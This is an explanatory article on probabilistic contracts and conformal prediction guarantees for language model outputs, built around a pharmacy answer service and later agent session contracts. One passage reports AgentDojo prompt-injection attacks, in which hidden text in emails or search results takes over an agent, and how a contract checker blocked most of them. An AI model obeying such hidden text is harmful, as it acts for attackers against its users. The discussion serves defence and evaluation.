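# Probabilistic contracts and conformal prediction guarantees for language model outputs

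## What it means to guarantee a language model's output with a stated probability

A language model continues a text one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment and draws one at random. Companies build these models into services where a wrong answer does damage, such as medical advice or customer refunds, and the people who buy or run those services want a promise about the output. One useful kind of promise specifies what the system needs from its surroundings, what property its output will then have, and with what probability. Two bodies of work help people make such promises. Engineers who assemble machines from other firms' parts write *contracts* for those parts, and statisticians use *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that set a threshold from labelled examples so that a model's answers are acceptable at a chosen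 rate.

### Why the promise has to be about a rate

The same prompt can give a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) measured this on real patient records from the English health service in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. They ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b ten times on identical input for each patient and scored every run between 0 and 1. Only 27 of 190 patients got highly consistent output, and the average gap between a patient's best and worst run was 0.55. A language model did the scoring, so some of that spread could have come from the scoring, but when they repeated the scoring alone, it varied only about a fifth as much. The system was more consistent on the cruder question of whether a patient needed any intervention, at least when it had flagged the patient. It repeated a flag on 96%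 of reruns, but repeated a decision to clear a patient on only 63%.

Whether a model answers at all can vary when the same prompt is repeated. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, researchers asked Google's Gemini each patient question three times in the same words, and Gemini refused some questions once, some twice and some all three times.

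Most services let users control how random the draw is by setting the "temperature". Outputs from cloud services still differ when the temperature is zero, even though the model should then always take the most probable fragment. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) gives three causes: rounding in the parallel arithmetic of graphics processors, the routing of requests to different hardware, and the way a single changed fragment early in a long answer alters everything after it. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found the same variation in supposedly deterministic settings.

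Even a perfectly repeatable system can give the same wrong answer every time. Kirchsteiger, Heiler and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline*, set the temperature to zero and had OpenAI's GPT-4o extract 36 pieces of information from each of ten Austrian medicine leaflets. It extracted 20 of the 36 correctly from every leaflet, but precautions scored only 0.20 out of 1 and interactions with other medicines 0.30. Ten leaflets are too few to give reliable rates, but they show that errors cluster in some topics. Because nobody knows which question the next user will ask, a guarantee for such a system is still about how often it succeeds.

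Some properties of an output can be guaranteed with certainty. A short program can check whether a field contains a whole number and reject any output where it doesn't. Kirchsteiger and colleagues found no formatting errors, even in fields whose content was wrong. Deciding whether advice about a drug interaction is acceptable takes judgement, so a realistic guarantee states how often the advice will be acceptable.

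### A pharmacy and its contract

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a service that answers customers' questions about their medicines. A *retriever*, which is a search program, finds the leaflet that fits the question. A language model writes an answer from that leaflet. A *checker* then either passes the answer to the customer or withholds it, and in the second case a pharmacist replies instead. The chain also has 999 past questions that its pharmacists have labelled: for each one they read the answers the system had drafted and marked them acceptable or not. Their rule for marking is the *admission function*. Here it might be that an answer is acceptable if it agrees with the leaflet and omits no warning that bears on the question. (The formulas for calibration contain n + 1, so 999 examples give round numbers.)

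A *contract* for one of these components consists of an assumption and a guarantee. The *assumption* is a condition on the component's surroundings. For the language model, it might be that the retriever has supplied the current leaflet for the right medicine. The *guarantee* is a condition on the component's own behaviour when the assumption holds, in this example that the pharmacists' rule would admit the answer. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives a similar example from retail, where the assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorisation information and the guarantee is that the system issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

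The division matters most when something goes wrong, because it shows which part to repair. If the retriever fetches the leaflet for the wrong drug and the model summarises it faithfully, the customer gets a bad answer, but the model has met its contract and the fault lies with the retriever.

The model's contract currently requires an acceptable answer every time, which no language model can guarantee. A *probabilistic contract* requires only that the guarantee hold with at least a stated probability, under a stated distribution of inputs. For the pharmacy, it might require acceptable answers to at least 90% of the questions customers send, given the right leaflet. A component's *level* is the probability that it actually meets its contract. A model that is right on 95% of dosage questions and 50% of interaction questions has a level anywhere between those figures, depending on the mix of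 questions, so a level means very little unless the input distribution is also stated.

### Getting the number from examples

A contract that guarantees a language model's output with 90% probability needs a method to justify that figure. Conformal prediction is one such method.

The *calibration set* consists of labelled examples not used to train the model, such as the pharmacy's 999 questions. The *score*, or nonconformity score, measures how badly a candidate answer fits the question according to the model. One simple choice is one minus the probability the model assigns to the candidate, so a candidate with probability 0.7 scores 0.3. The method computes a threshold from the scores in the calibration set. When a new question arrives, the system returns every candidate whose score does not exceed the threshold, which may be one answer or several. *Coverage* is the probability that this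 returned set contains an acceptable answer. If nine in ten of the pharmacy's sets contain an answer its pharmacists would accept, coverage is 90%. The user chooses the failure probability they will accept, called the *error rate* α, and aims for coverage of 1 − α, so an α of 0.1 means a target of 90%.

The method's only condition on the data is that observations are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes this informally as the sequence being equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy the condition, and so do draws without replacement from a finite pool. For example, if someone shuffles 1,000 customer questions, labels the first 999 and keeps the last for the test, any of the 1,000 was equally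 likely to be last. The condition fails if the 999 questions date from winter and the next one arrives in hay fever season. Any difference between the process that produced the calibration data and the one that produces the data in use is a *distribution shift*. In a contract, exchangeability is one of the assumptions, along with the right leaflet.

*Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, calls exchangeability unrealistic for many language tasks because most text generation methods make each word depend on the words before it. This is a serious problem when each word is a data point. The pharmacy treats a whole question with its answers as one data point, and whole questions can still be exchangeable when the words within an answer depend on each other.

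The result is a *marginal guarantee*, which holds on average over prompts and calibration sets but not necessarily for each prompt. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses two groups of people to show how much an average can hide, and the same arithmetic applies to the pharmacy. If one question in ten concerns interactions between medicines, and the returned set never contains an acceptable answer to those questions but always contains one for the rest, coverage is exactly the promised 90%, yet every customer who asks about an interaction is badly served. GPT-4o's uneven performance on the Austrian leaflets makes a milder version of this quite plausible. A *conditional guarantee* holds within a specified group of prompts or given a specified event, for example 90% coverage among interaction questions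 alone.

### Three readings of "90%"

A supplier who tells the pharmacy that the system is "90% reliable" could mean at least three things.

Suppose a customer asks a language model whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. A 90% reliability figure gives the probability that her particular answer is right, as people naturally assume, only if it holds for questions exactly like hers. That would be the most specific kind of conditional guarantee. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) restates a known result that no method can achieve this exactly from a finite sample without strong assumptions. The calibration set probably contains no other copy of her question. A marginal guarantee holds only on average across prompts, so easy prompts tend to get more than 90% reliability and hard prompts less.

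Researchers often rerun a model on the same question and count how often its answers agree, as evidence of the model's confidence. This rate of agreement could serve as the score in a conformal method, but it can't be used as the probability that an answer is right, because a model can be confidently and repeatedly wrong.

**Answers to questions of this kind are right 90% of the time.** This claim is about a fixed system, including its threshold, and its accuracy over the long run of questions it will receive. This is probably what the pharmacy's manager wants to know. The true figure may be 91% or 87%. Nobody knows it exactly, but the chain can estimate it by having pharmacists mark answers to new questions.

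**The procedure, over repeated calibration, gives sets that contain a right answer 90% of the time.** Basic conformal prediction supports this statement. The 90% is an average over both the next question and the calibration set, which could have come out differently. If a hundred pharmacy chains had the same software and the same kind of customers, and each calibrated at 90% on its own 999 questions, each would end up with a slightly different threshold and so a slightly different long-run coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of that coverage, a result they credit to the statistician Vladimir Vovk. For 999 examples and α = 0.1, with no tied scores, it is a Beta distribution with parameters 900 and 100, which has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of just under one percentage point. Nearly half of the chains would therefore have true coverage below 90% despite following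 the procedure correctly, though only about two would fall below 88%.

The second and third readings differ by a percentage point or two when the calibration set has about a thousand examples, the size Angelopoulos and Bates suggest for most purposes. The difference shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many labelled examples. With fifty labelled questions, the difference could matter a great deal.

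The third reading also concerns sets. If the system returns five candidates and four are wrong, the set counts as a success if the fifth is acceptable. A pharmacist could pick out the acceptable one, but a customer probably couldn't. The chain also can't show customers only the single-answer sets and keep the 90% guarantee, because that figure is an average over sets of every size, and single-answer sets may do worse than the rest.

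### Where the two traditions come from

Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, trace the need for contracts to a change in the aerospace and car industries. Manufacturers that used to design their machines in house began to bring in whole subsystems from specialised suppliers, and design errors started to surface late, when the parts were first put together. A contract states what a supplier's part must do and what the rest of the machine will provide for it. Software engineers had developed a similar practice, "Design by Contract", in which a programmer states what must be true before a piece of code runs and what will be true afterwards. Delahaye and Caillaud added probabilities, so that a manufacturer could give a supplier the distribution of certain inputs and ask for a part "ensuring that 90% of the runs will satisfy the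 contract".

Conformal prediction began in the theory of randomness. Vovk, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow, worked on what makes a finite sequence look random. Angelopoulos and Bates describe how the measure of an item's strangeness within a sequence eventually became the nonconformity score. Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the framework between 1996 and 1999. Work with Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou in 2002 produced the version with a separate calibration set, which is now the most common. Glenn Shafer coined the name in December 2003. Computer scientists came to it late. The survey of language applications counted 16 computer science preprints containing the phrase "conformal prediction" in 2018 and 224 in 2023.

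Each tradition lacks something the other has. Delahaye and Caillaud assume the distribution of inputs is known, but no pharmacy can write down the distribution of its customers' questions. Conformal prediction uses examples instead of a known distribution, but its basic form covers only a single predictor, and the pharmacy has three components in sequence.

Work published in 2026 has begun to join probabilistic contracts with conformal prediction, mostly for *agents*, language models that take actions through tools over many steps. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses contracts that require an agent to respect its hard constraints through a whole session with at least a stated probability, provided that certain conditions hold at the start. *PASC* (2026) extends conformal prediction to pipelines of several stages, with a joint coverage guarantee for all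 stages. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) puts conformal certificates in the same catalogue as conditions that must hold before and after an agent acts.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a chain of probabilistic contracts for agents. They suggest that some of the probabilities could be estimated with conformal methods that don't require exchangeability, though they say nobody has yet extended such methods to their setting. They argue that the usual assumption of independent, identically distributed data is untenable, partly because identical instructions can produce different plans. This seems too strong for single answers. If customers' questions are independent draws from one distribution, and the model samples afresh for each by the same rule, then the question-answer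 pairs are also independent and identically distributed, however much the answers vary. Their other argument, that each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, is much harder to rebut.

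## Writing a probabilistic contract for a component

So far, the pharmacy chain's contract for its language model consists of one sentence about leaflets and a figure of 90%. To test the model against it, the chain must decide what counts as one trial, who sets the mix of questions, and how to score trials in which the retriever sends the wrong leaflet. The scoring decision can change the same model's score from 50% to 95%.

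### The ordinary contract

Delahaye and Caillaud build their theory on *runs*. A run is a complete record of a component's inputs and outputs, so one run of the pharmacy's language model consists of a question, a leaflet and an answer. The assumption A is the set of runs in which the component's surroundings behave as they should, and the guarantee G is the set of runs in which the component behaves as it should. They call the component an implementation, written M, and define it as the set of all runs it can produce. M satisfies the contract (A, G) when every run of M that lies in A also lies in G.

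The model may write anything when the leaflet was wrong, so a run breaks its contract only if the leaflet was right and the answer was unacceptable. The contract can therefore be rewritten in what Delahaye and Caillaud call the *canonical form*, which replaces the guarantee G with "not A, or G" and requires every run of M to lie in this larger set. Exactly the same components satisfy an ordinary contract in either form, but the choice of form can make a large difference for probabilistic contracts.

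### Adding a distribution

To bring in probability, Delahaye and Caillaud separate the variables a component controls from those its surroundings control. Some of the uncontrolled inputs get a probability distribution. The rest stay free, meaning that they may take any value and nobody puts odds on them. A probabilistic contract is then an ordinary contract in canonical form, plus a list of the random inputs and a distribution over their histories (the values they take in the course of a run). M satisfies it at level β when

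P(every run of M with these random inputs lies in G) ≥ β.

The definition is cautious because the word "every" covers the free inputs. Suppose the pharmacy's customers send ten equally likely questions, and leaflets come in an old and a new layout, with unknown odds of each. The model answers eight of the questions acceptably from either layout. It fails one question only with the old layout and another only with the new. Its success rate is 90% with either layout, but its level is 0.8 because only eight questions are safe with both. Delahaye and Caillaud considered a looser rule that counts a history as a success if some setting of the free inputs keeps the component within its guarantee. They rejected it because people who reuse a component want it to behave safely whatever they ask of it.

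Language models don't quite fit this theory, because it assumes that all randomness comes from the component's surroundings, and a language model draws its own words at random. If the draw counts as a free choice, a question succeeds only when every answer the model could produce is acceptable. A model that samples from its full vocabulary gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, so its level would be close to zero. The simplest remedy is to treat the draw as another random input, alongside the customer's question. *Probabilistic contracts for component-based design* (Gössler, Xu and Girault, 2012) instead places probabilities inside the component, to represent its internal choices or its reliability. Either approach works for the pharmacy as long as the contract fixes the sampling settings, because changing the temperature changes the distribution of answers.

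The contract specifies the distribution of questions, so the same model can meet a requirement under one contract and miss it under another. Take the model from the previous section that is right on 95% of dosage questions and 50% of interaction questions. Under a contract with nine dosage questions to every interaction question, its level is 0.905, which meets a 90% requirement. Under a contract with a 60:40 mix, its level is 0.77, which misses it. A supplier who promises 90% promises it only for the mix in the contract, and hasn't broken the promise if the pharmacy's customers send a different mix and the level falls below 90%.

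### Replacing one contract with another

One contract *refines* another when it assumes less and promises more. Any component that satisfies the first contract then satisfies the second too, so a buyer who asked for the second can accept a component built to the first. In terms of runs, the first contract's set A contains the second's, because a weaker assumption admits more situations, and its canonical guarantee lies inside the second's. For example, if the pharmacy asked for acceptable answers from current leaflets, it can use a model that gives acceptable answers of under 100 words from current or superseded leaflets.

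For one probabilistic contract to refine another, Delahaye and Caillaud also require both to give the same distribution to the random inputs they share. So if a supplier has shown 99% on questions from hospital pharmacists, that contract doesn't refine the chain's contract for 90% on questions from customers.

### What happens to the score when the assumption fails

Suppose the assumption A holds in 10% of runs and the component keeps its guarantee G in half of those. The canonical form counts the 90% of runs where A fails as successes, along with the 5% where both A and G hold, so P(not A, or G) is 0.95. We call this the *breach-free rate*, because it is the share of all runs in which the component did not break its promise. The *conditional rate*, P(G given A), is 0.5. A supplier could advertise either rate as the component's reliability.

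The two are related by

P(not A, or G) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(G given A)).

The breach-free rate is therefore never lower than the conditional rate, and the gap closes as P(A) approaches 1. Anyone who knows P(A) can convert one rate into the other. If the assumption holds in 90% of runs, a breach-free rate of 0.95 implies a conditional rate of about 0.94. If it holds in only 5% of runs, the same breach-free rate may mean that the component failed every time the assumption held.

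Delahaye and Caillaud put every contract in canonical form, so a contract's level is a breach-free rate when its assumption depends on the random inputs. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) also assumes canonical form throughout. The breach-free rate is useful to an engineer who wants to know how often a component will cause a fault. It is less suitable for a customer, and it gives suppliers a reason to write narrow assumptions, because excluding situations raises the score.

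Delahaye and Caillaud also show how to recover when an assumption turns out to be unrealistic. In their example, two suppliers build parts assuming that a certain failure never happens, but the buyer later discovers that it can. Instead of starting again, the buyer multiplies the level already achieved by a factor γ, the probability that the system behaves well given that it met the old contract. With made-up figures for the pharmacy, the retriever sends the right leaflet for 900 of 1,000 questions, and the model answers 855 of those acceptably. By luck it also answers 20 of the other 100 acceptably. The breach-free rate is 955 in 1,000 and γ is 875/955, or about 0.916. Multiplying them gives 0.875, the share of all customers who got an acceptable answer. This is valid only if γ describes the component in use. Another model with the same breach-free rate might answer none of the wrong-leaflet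 questions acceptably, and then only 85.5% of customers would get an acceptable answer.

Hampus and Nyberg use a much stricter reading in *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*. They require the guarantee to hold with probability at least p for each separate input that satisfies the assumption. The model with the 95% and 50% success rates passes a 90% contract on average under the nine-to-one mix. It fails under the stricter reading because interaction questions also satisfy the assumption, and it succeeds on only 50% of them.

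In their worked example, the stricter reading guarantees the buyer a higher probability of getting enough power. A main generator must run for six hours with probability at least 0.7. If it runs for at least three hours, which charges the backup, the backup must supply power for the two hours after the main generator fails with probability at least 0.8. The buyer wants seven hours of power with probability above 0.45. If the backup is 80% reliable after every possible history of the main generator, the buyer gets at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If it is 80% reliable only on average, all its failures might occur in the runs where the main generator lasted six hours, so the buyer is guaranteed only 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Hampus and Nyberg's checking algorithm uses averages, so it confirms this design but would return "unknown" if the buyer required 0.53, even though the design meets that requirement.

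The stricter contract is not achievable for a language model because it requires a guarantee about each individual question, which the previous section ruled out. The pharmacy must instead use the conditional rate, averaged over questions.

More recent theories allow for learned components. In *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts*, Hampus and Nyberg include machine learning and human behaviour among the sources of randomness that engineers must consider. They give rules for proving that the components' contracts together imply the system's contract, and apply them to an automatic emergency brake. Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues (2025) discuss the same kind of contract in *Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems*.

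### The coverage guarantee as a contract

Conformal prediction fits this scheme if we treat the calibration examples as inputs. One run then consists of the 999 labelled questions, the threshold the system computes from them, one new question, and the set of answers the system returns. The guarantee is that the set contains an acceptable answer, and the level is 1 − α.

Where Delahaye and Caillaud require one known distribution, the conformal contract covers a whole family of them at once:

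for every distribution under which the 1,000 examples are exchangeable, P(the set contains an acceptable answer) ≥ 1 − α.

Exchangeability therefore belongs where Delahaye and Caillaud put the distribution, not in A. A pharmacist can check on each run whether the retriever supplied the right leaflet, but no single question can show whether exchangeability holds, because it is a property of the process that generates the questions. One hay fever question in January proves nothing, though five hundred in a row would be strong evidence that something had changed. Until there is enough such evidence, neither side can show that the assumption has failed. A later section explains how to weigh it.

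The contract also has to specify which questions the 90% applies to, which depends on the calibration examples the pharmacy selects. Suppose its pharmacists find that 19 of the 999 examples came with the wrong leaflet. If they drop those 19, the remaining 980 are still exchangeable with the next question that comes with the right leaflet, because the pharmacists applied the same test to each example separately. A threshold computed from the 980 gives 90% coverage among questions with the right leaflet, which is the conditional rate. If they keep all 999, the 90% applies to all questions, whether or not the retriever supplied the right leaflet, and describes the retriever and the model together.

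### Contracts for whole sessions

Agents work through many steps, so a promise about one answer isn't enough for them. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, builds an agent's contract from four parts:

- **Preconditions** must hold before the session starts. They play the part of the assumption.
- **Invariants** are conditions on the agent's state at every step, for example that it emits no personal data.
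- **Governance policies** are conditions on its actions, such as a spending limit.
- **Recovery** assigns corrective actions to a broken constraint, such as prompting the model again.

Invariants and policies can be hard or soft. The agent must never break a hard constraint, but it may break a soft one for a while if it recovers.

Bhardwaj calls the probabilistic version *(p, δ, k)-satisfaction*. An agent achieves it over a session of a given length if it meets two requirements, given that the preconditions hold at the start. With probability at least p, every hard constraint holds at every step. Also with probability at least p, whenever the share of satisfied soft constraints drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps and before the session ends.

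The paper's introduction describes this more generously, saying that deviations "remain within tolerance δ". But the definition lets an agent break all its soft constraints at once, provided it recovers within k steps. It also lets an agent with ten soft constraints ignore one of them for the entire session if δ is 0.1. The probability p applies to each statement separately, so p = 0.95 guarantees only that both hold in at least 90% of sessions. These rates are conditional, as the buyer of an agent would want, because a session that starts with a failed precondition should not count in the agent's favor.

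Because p covers a whole session, small error rates add up. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each step, independently of the other steps, gets through 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the chance that no violation goes unrepaired is at least 95%. This figure comes from a linear lower bound. Under the same independence assumption, the exact probability is 0.9995 to the power of 100, so it still decays exponentially with the number of steps, but much more slowly. Bhardwaj therefore overstates the effect by describing it as turning exponential decay into linear decay. Recovery doesn't help with hard constraints, because a single violation breaches the contract.

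Bhardwaj also bounds *drift*, the gradual departure of an agent from its contract over a long session. The drift score D combines the share of broken constraints with a measure of how far the agent's recent mix of actions has moved from a reference mix, and it lies between 0 and 1. For the theorem, Bhardwaj assumes that drift follows the equation

dD = (a − γD) dt + σ dW.

Drift D grows at a constant rate a, enforcement reduces it at a rate γD, and the last term adds random noise of size σ. This γ is unrelated to Delahaye and Caillaud's. The long-run average of D is a/γ, which Bhardwaj writes as α/γ, but α already stands for the error rate here. With a drift rate of 0.02 per step and a recovery rate of 0.1, the average would settle at 0.2.

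The result is standard mathematics for this equation, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, but it doesn't show that agents follow the equation. The rates have to stay constant through the session, and a customer who turns hostile halfway through would presumably change them. The bound is on average drift, so drift will exceed it much of the time. Bhardwaj's main condition, γ > a, guarantees only that the average is below 1, and D as Bhardwaj defines it can't exceed 1 anyway.

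The abstract conflates two different tests. For one, Bhardwaj wrote a benchmark of 200 scenarios and ran the enforcement software on them. Each scenario is a synthetic record of five to eight agent steps with the violations already marked, and no language model was involved. The software found every marked violation, which shows that it implements the contract language correctly.

The other test consisted of 1,980 live sessions with seven models from six vendors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Agents under contract complied with 88–100% of hard constraints, depending on the model, and their average drift stayed below 0.27. The software detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session of a kind that went undetected without contracts. Recovery succeeded 17% to 100% of the time, so a buyer would need the figure for their own model. In the main comparison, only the agents under contract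 had the rules in their prompts, so the effect of enforcing the rules can't be separated from the effect of telling the model what they are. GPT-4o-mini judged compliance and was also one of the seven models tested, though Bhardwaj had a human expert annotate 100 sessions as a check on the judge. None of these averages is a value of p, which would require counting the sessions with no hard violation and allowing for sampling error, a calibration problem.

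### Contracts without probabilities

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes ContrAgent, a system whose contracts state assumptions and guarantees in temporal logic, without probabilities. Temporal logic is a notation for conditions on sequences of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The formulas combine tests that a program can compute from the agent's tool calls, such as whether the agent has called the refund tool, for what amount, and how often. One contract requires approval before any refund and caps refunds at $42. If the agent has approval and proposes a $50 refund, the checker rejects the call before any money moves.

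The checker reports failed assumptions separately from broken guarantees. Before a contract is used, the checker also tests whether any environment could meet its assumption. If none could, every component would satisfy the contract, with a breach-free rate of 1. Some breaches can be detected only at the end of a session. For example, if the agent must send a confirmation after each refund, a missing confirmation counts as a breach only once the session closes.

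The researchers ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without the checker on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with explicit procedures. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks it refused.

| Method | Success | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% |
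| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, safety under prompting fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%, because its verdicts don't depend on the model.

This certainty covers only what the tests can check. On recorded attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, in which attackers hide text in emails or search results to take over an agent, ContrAgent cut the success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% without using a detector for the hostile text. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so the checker had nothing to block. For another benchmark, the researchers wrote contracts for the 37 policy rules that a program can check using tool names, arguments and call order. They left out rules that need facts from the database. Tests of this kind also can't decide whether advice about a drug interaction is acceptable.

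The pharmacy can use both kinds of contract. The rule "Never send an answer that the checker hasn't passed" suits temporal logic, and the chain can enforce it every time. A contract on the quality of the answer needs a probability level. When a program can check a rule, running the program over recorded sessions also gives cheap, repeatable labels for estimating how often an agent follows the rule.

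### The pharmacy's two contracts

The retriever and the answering model could have the following contracts. The levels are illustrative.

| | Retriever | Answering model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption about each question | The customer names medicines the chain sells, and their current leaflets are on file | The retriever has supplied the current leaflet for every medicine the customer named |
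| Assumption about the process | Questions follow the same distribution as the chain's test questions | The calibration questions and the next question are exchangeable |
| Fixed conditions | Search software and leaflet file format | Model version, sampling settings and the pharmacists' marking rule |
| Guarantee | It returns the current leaflet for every medicine the customer named | The returned set contains an answer the pharmacists would accept |
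| Level | 98% of questions that meet the assumption | 90% of questions that meet the assumption, averaged over calibration sets |

Both levels are conditional rates. For each question, the retriever guarantees exactly what the model assumes, so the two contracts can later be combined in a chain, and their levels multiply under suitable conditions. Because the retriever rarely fails, the choice between a conditional rate and a breach-free rate hardly matters for the model. If the leaflets are right for 98% of questions, a conditional rate of 0.90 corresponds to a breach-free rate of 0.902. The two rates could differ widely for a model that handled only questions on which the retriever often fails.

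The words "every medicine the customer named" replace the earlier "the right medicine". The customer who asked about taking ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets needs two leaflets. Under the earlier wording, the retriever could arguably meet its contract by fetching only the ibuprofen leaflet, and the model could then answer faithfully from that leaflet but miss a warning printed only in the other. If she had written "my blood-pressure tablets" without naming them, her question would fall outside the retriever's contract, and the chain would have to ask her which tablets she takes or pass her to a pharmacist.

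## Calibrating a threshold from labelled examples

The 90% in the answering model's contract was only an example, but the pharmacy chain can get a real guarantee from its 999 labelled questions. This is simplest when the model picks from a fixed list of answers. Suppose every question asks whether two medicines can be taken together, and the service has four standard replies: "yes", "yes, but some hours apart", "no" and "see a doctor first". The pharmacists have marked the one correct reply to each past question, and the model gives each of the four replies a probability.

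### Split conformal prediction

The version of conformal prediction with a separate calibration set is called *split* conformal prediction. It has three steps:

1. For each of the n calibration questions, compute the score of the correct reply, here one minus the probability the model gave it.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score of rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up".
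3. For a new question, return every reply whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With n = 999 and α = 0.1, k is 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The service then returns every reply that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives the four replies 0.70, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.04, the service returns the first two. If the model gives one reply 0.95, the service returns only that one.

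A very accurate model can produce empty sets. If the 900th smallest score is 0.4, a reply needs a probability of at least 0.6 to be included, and on some questions no reply reaches 0.6. The chain can avoid this by always including the most probable reply, which cannot lower coverage.

### Why the coverage is at least 90%

We assume for now that no two scores are equal. Because the 1,000 questions are exchangeable, the unknown score of the correct reply to the new question is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 1,000 when ranked with the 999 calibration scores. The returned set contains the correct reply exactly when this score is no higher than the 900th smallest calibration score. This happens when its rank among all 1,000 scores is at most 900, which has probability 900/1,000.

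In general the probability is k/(n+1). Rounding up adds less than one rank, so

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct reply) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

The lower bound still holds when scores tie. The rank argument works if we break ties at random, and returning every reply that ties with the threshold can only raise coverage. The upper bound can fail when many questions share a score. For example, a score based on how many of ten repeated answers agree has only eleven possible values, so coverage can be well above the target.

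The n + 1 in the formula matters most for small samples. With ten examples and a 90% target, the formula gives the tenth smallest score as the threshold, which covers the correct reply 10/11 of the time, or 91%. Using n instead would give the ninth smallest score, which covers it only 9/11 of the time, or 82%.

The proof doesn't require a good model or a good score. If the scores were random noise, each reply would fall under the threshold 90% of the time, so the service would return 3.6 of the four replies on average. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore treat the choice of score as the main engineering decision. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found that sets grew as the required coverage rose, and that better models reached the same coverage with smaller sets.

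Using one minus the probability as the score tends to give the smallest sets, but Angelopoulos and Bates warn that these sets cover hard groups of questions too rarely and easy ones too often. As an alternative, they describe *adaptive prediction sets*, where the score is the sum of the probabilities from the most probable reply down to the correct one. In the example above, if the second reply is correct, its score is 0.70 + 0.18 = 0.88.

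The proof requires the chain to fix the model, the prompt and the scoring rule before it looks at the calibration scores. If staff try twenty prompts on the 999 questions and keep the one with the smallest prediction sets, they have fitted the prompt to those questions, and the next question's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among theirs. They need separate examples to choose the prompt.

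### How coverage varies with the calibration set

As the example of the hundred pharmacy chains showed, long-run coverage varies with the calibration set and follows a Beta distribution. We can see why by replacing each score with its percentile among all scores the system would ever produce. If the questions are independent draws and the scores have no ties, these percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The system's long-run coverage is the percentile of its threshold, which is the k-th smallest of n uniform draws and so follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k.

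The mean of this distribution is k/(n+1), the coverage from the rank argument. When (n+1)α is a whole number, the variance is α(1−α)/(n+2), so at α = 0.1 the standard deviation is about 0.03 for 99 examples and 0.01 for 999. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the lower tail shows how often an unlucky calibration set gives low coverage. With 99 examples, about 24% of calibration sets give long-run coverage below 88%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%. The share below 88% falls to about 2% with 999 examples.

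### When some errors are worse than others

Split conformal prediction counts each set as a hit or a miss. If the service instead lists the warnings that apply to a customer's medicines, leaving out one of five warnings is a smaller failure than leaving out all five, so the chain might want to limit the average share of warnings missed.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to such cases. The system has a setting λ, and a higher λ makes it more cautious. Here it might list every warning to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − λ. Each calibration question has a loss at each setting, in this case the share of its warnings that the list misses. The loss must never exceed some number B, which is 1 for a share, and must never rise as λ rises. Conformal risk control then chooses the smallest λ for which

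n/(n+1) × (average calibration loss at λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next question is then at most α. For the pharmacy, with α = 0.1, the losses on the 999 questions can total at most 99. If each loss is 0 or 1, this allows 99 misses and the threshold is again the 900th smallest score, so split conformal prediction is a special case.

The proof starts with the smallest λ at which the average of all 1,000 losses, including the new one, is at most α. This λ doesn't depend on the order of the questions, so by exchangeability the expected loss on the new question is at most α. In practice the new loss is unknown, so the formula uses the largest possible loss, B, in its place, which gives a λ at least as high. Since the loss never rises with λ, the bound still holds.

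Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10% on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average was within the limit, but many individual splits exceeded it. As with coverage, the average can also be 10% when one customer in ten misses every warning and the others miss none.

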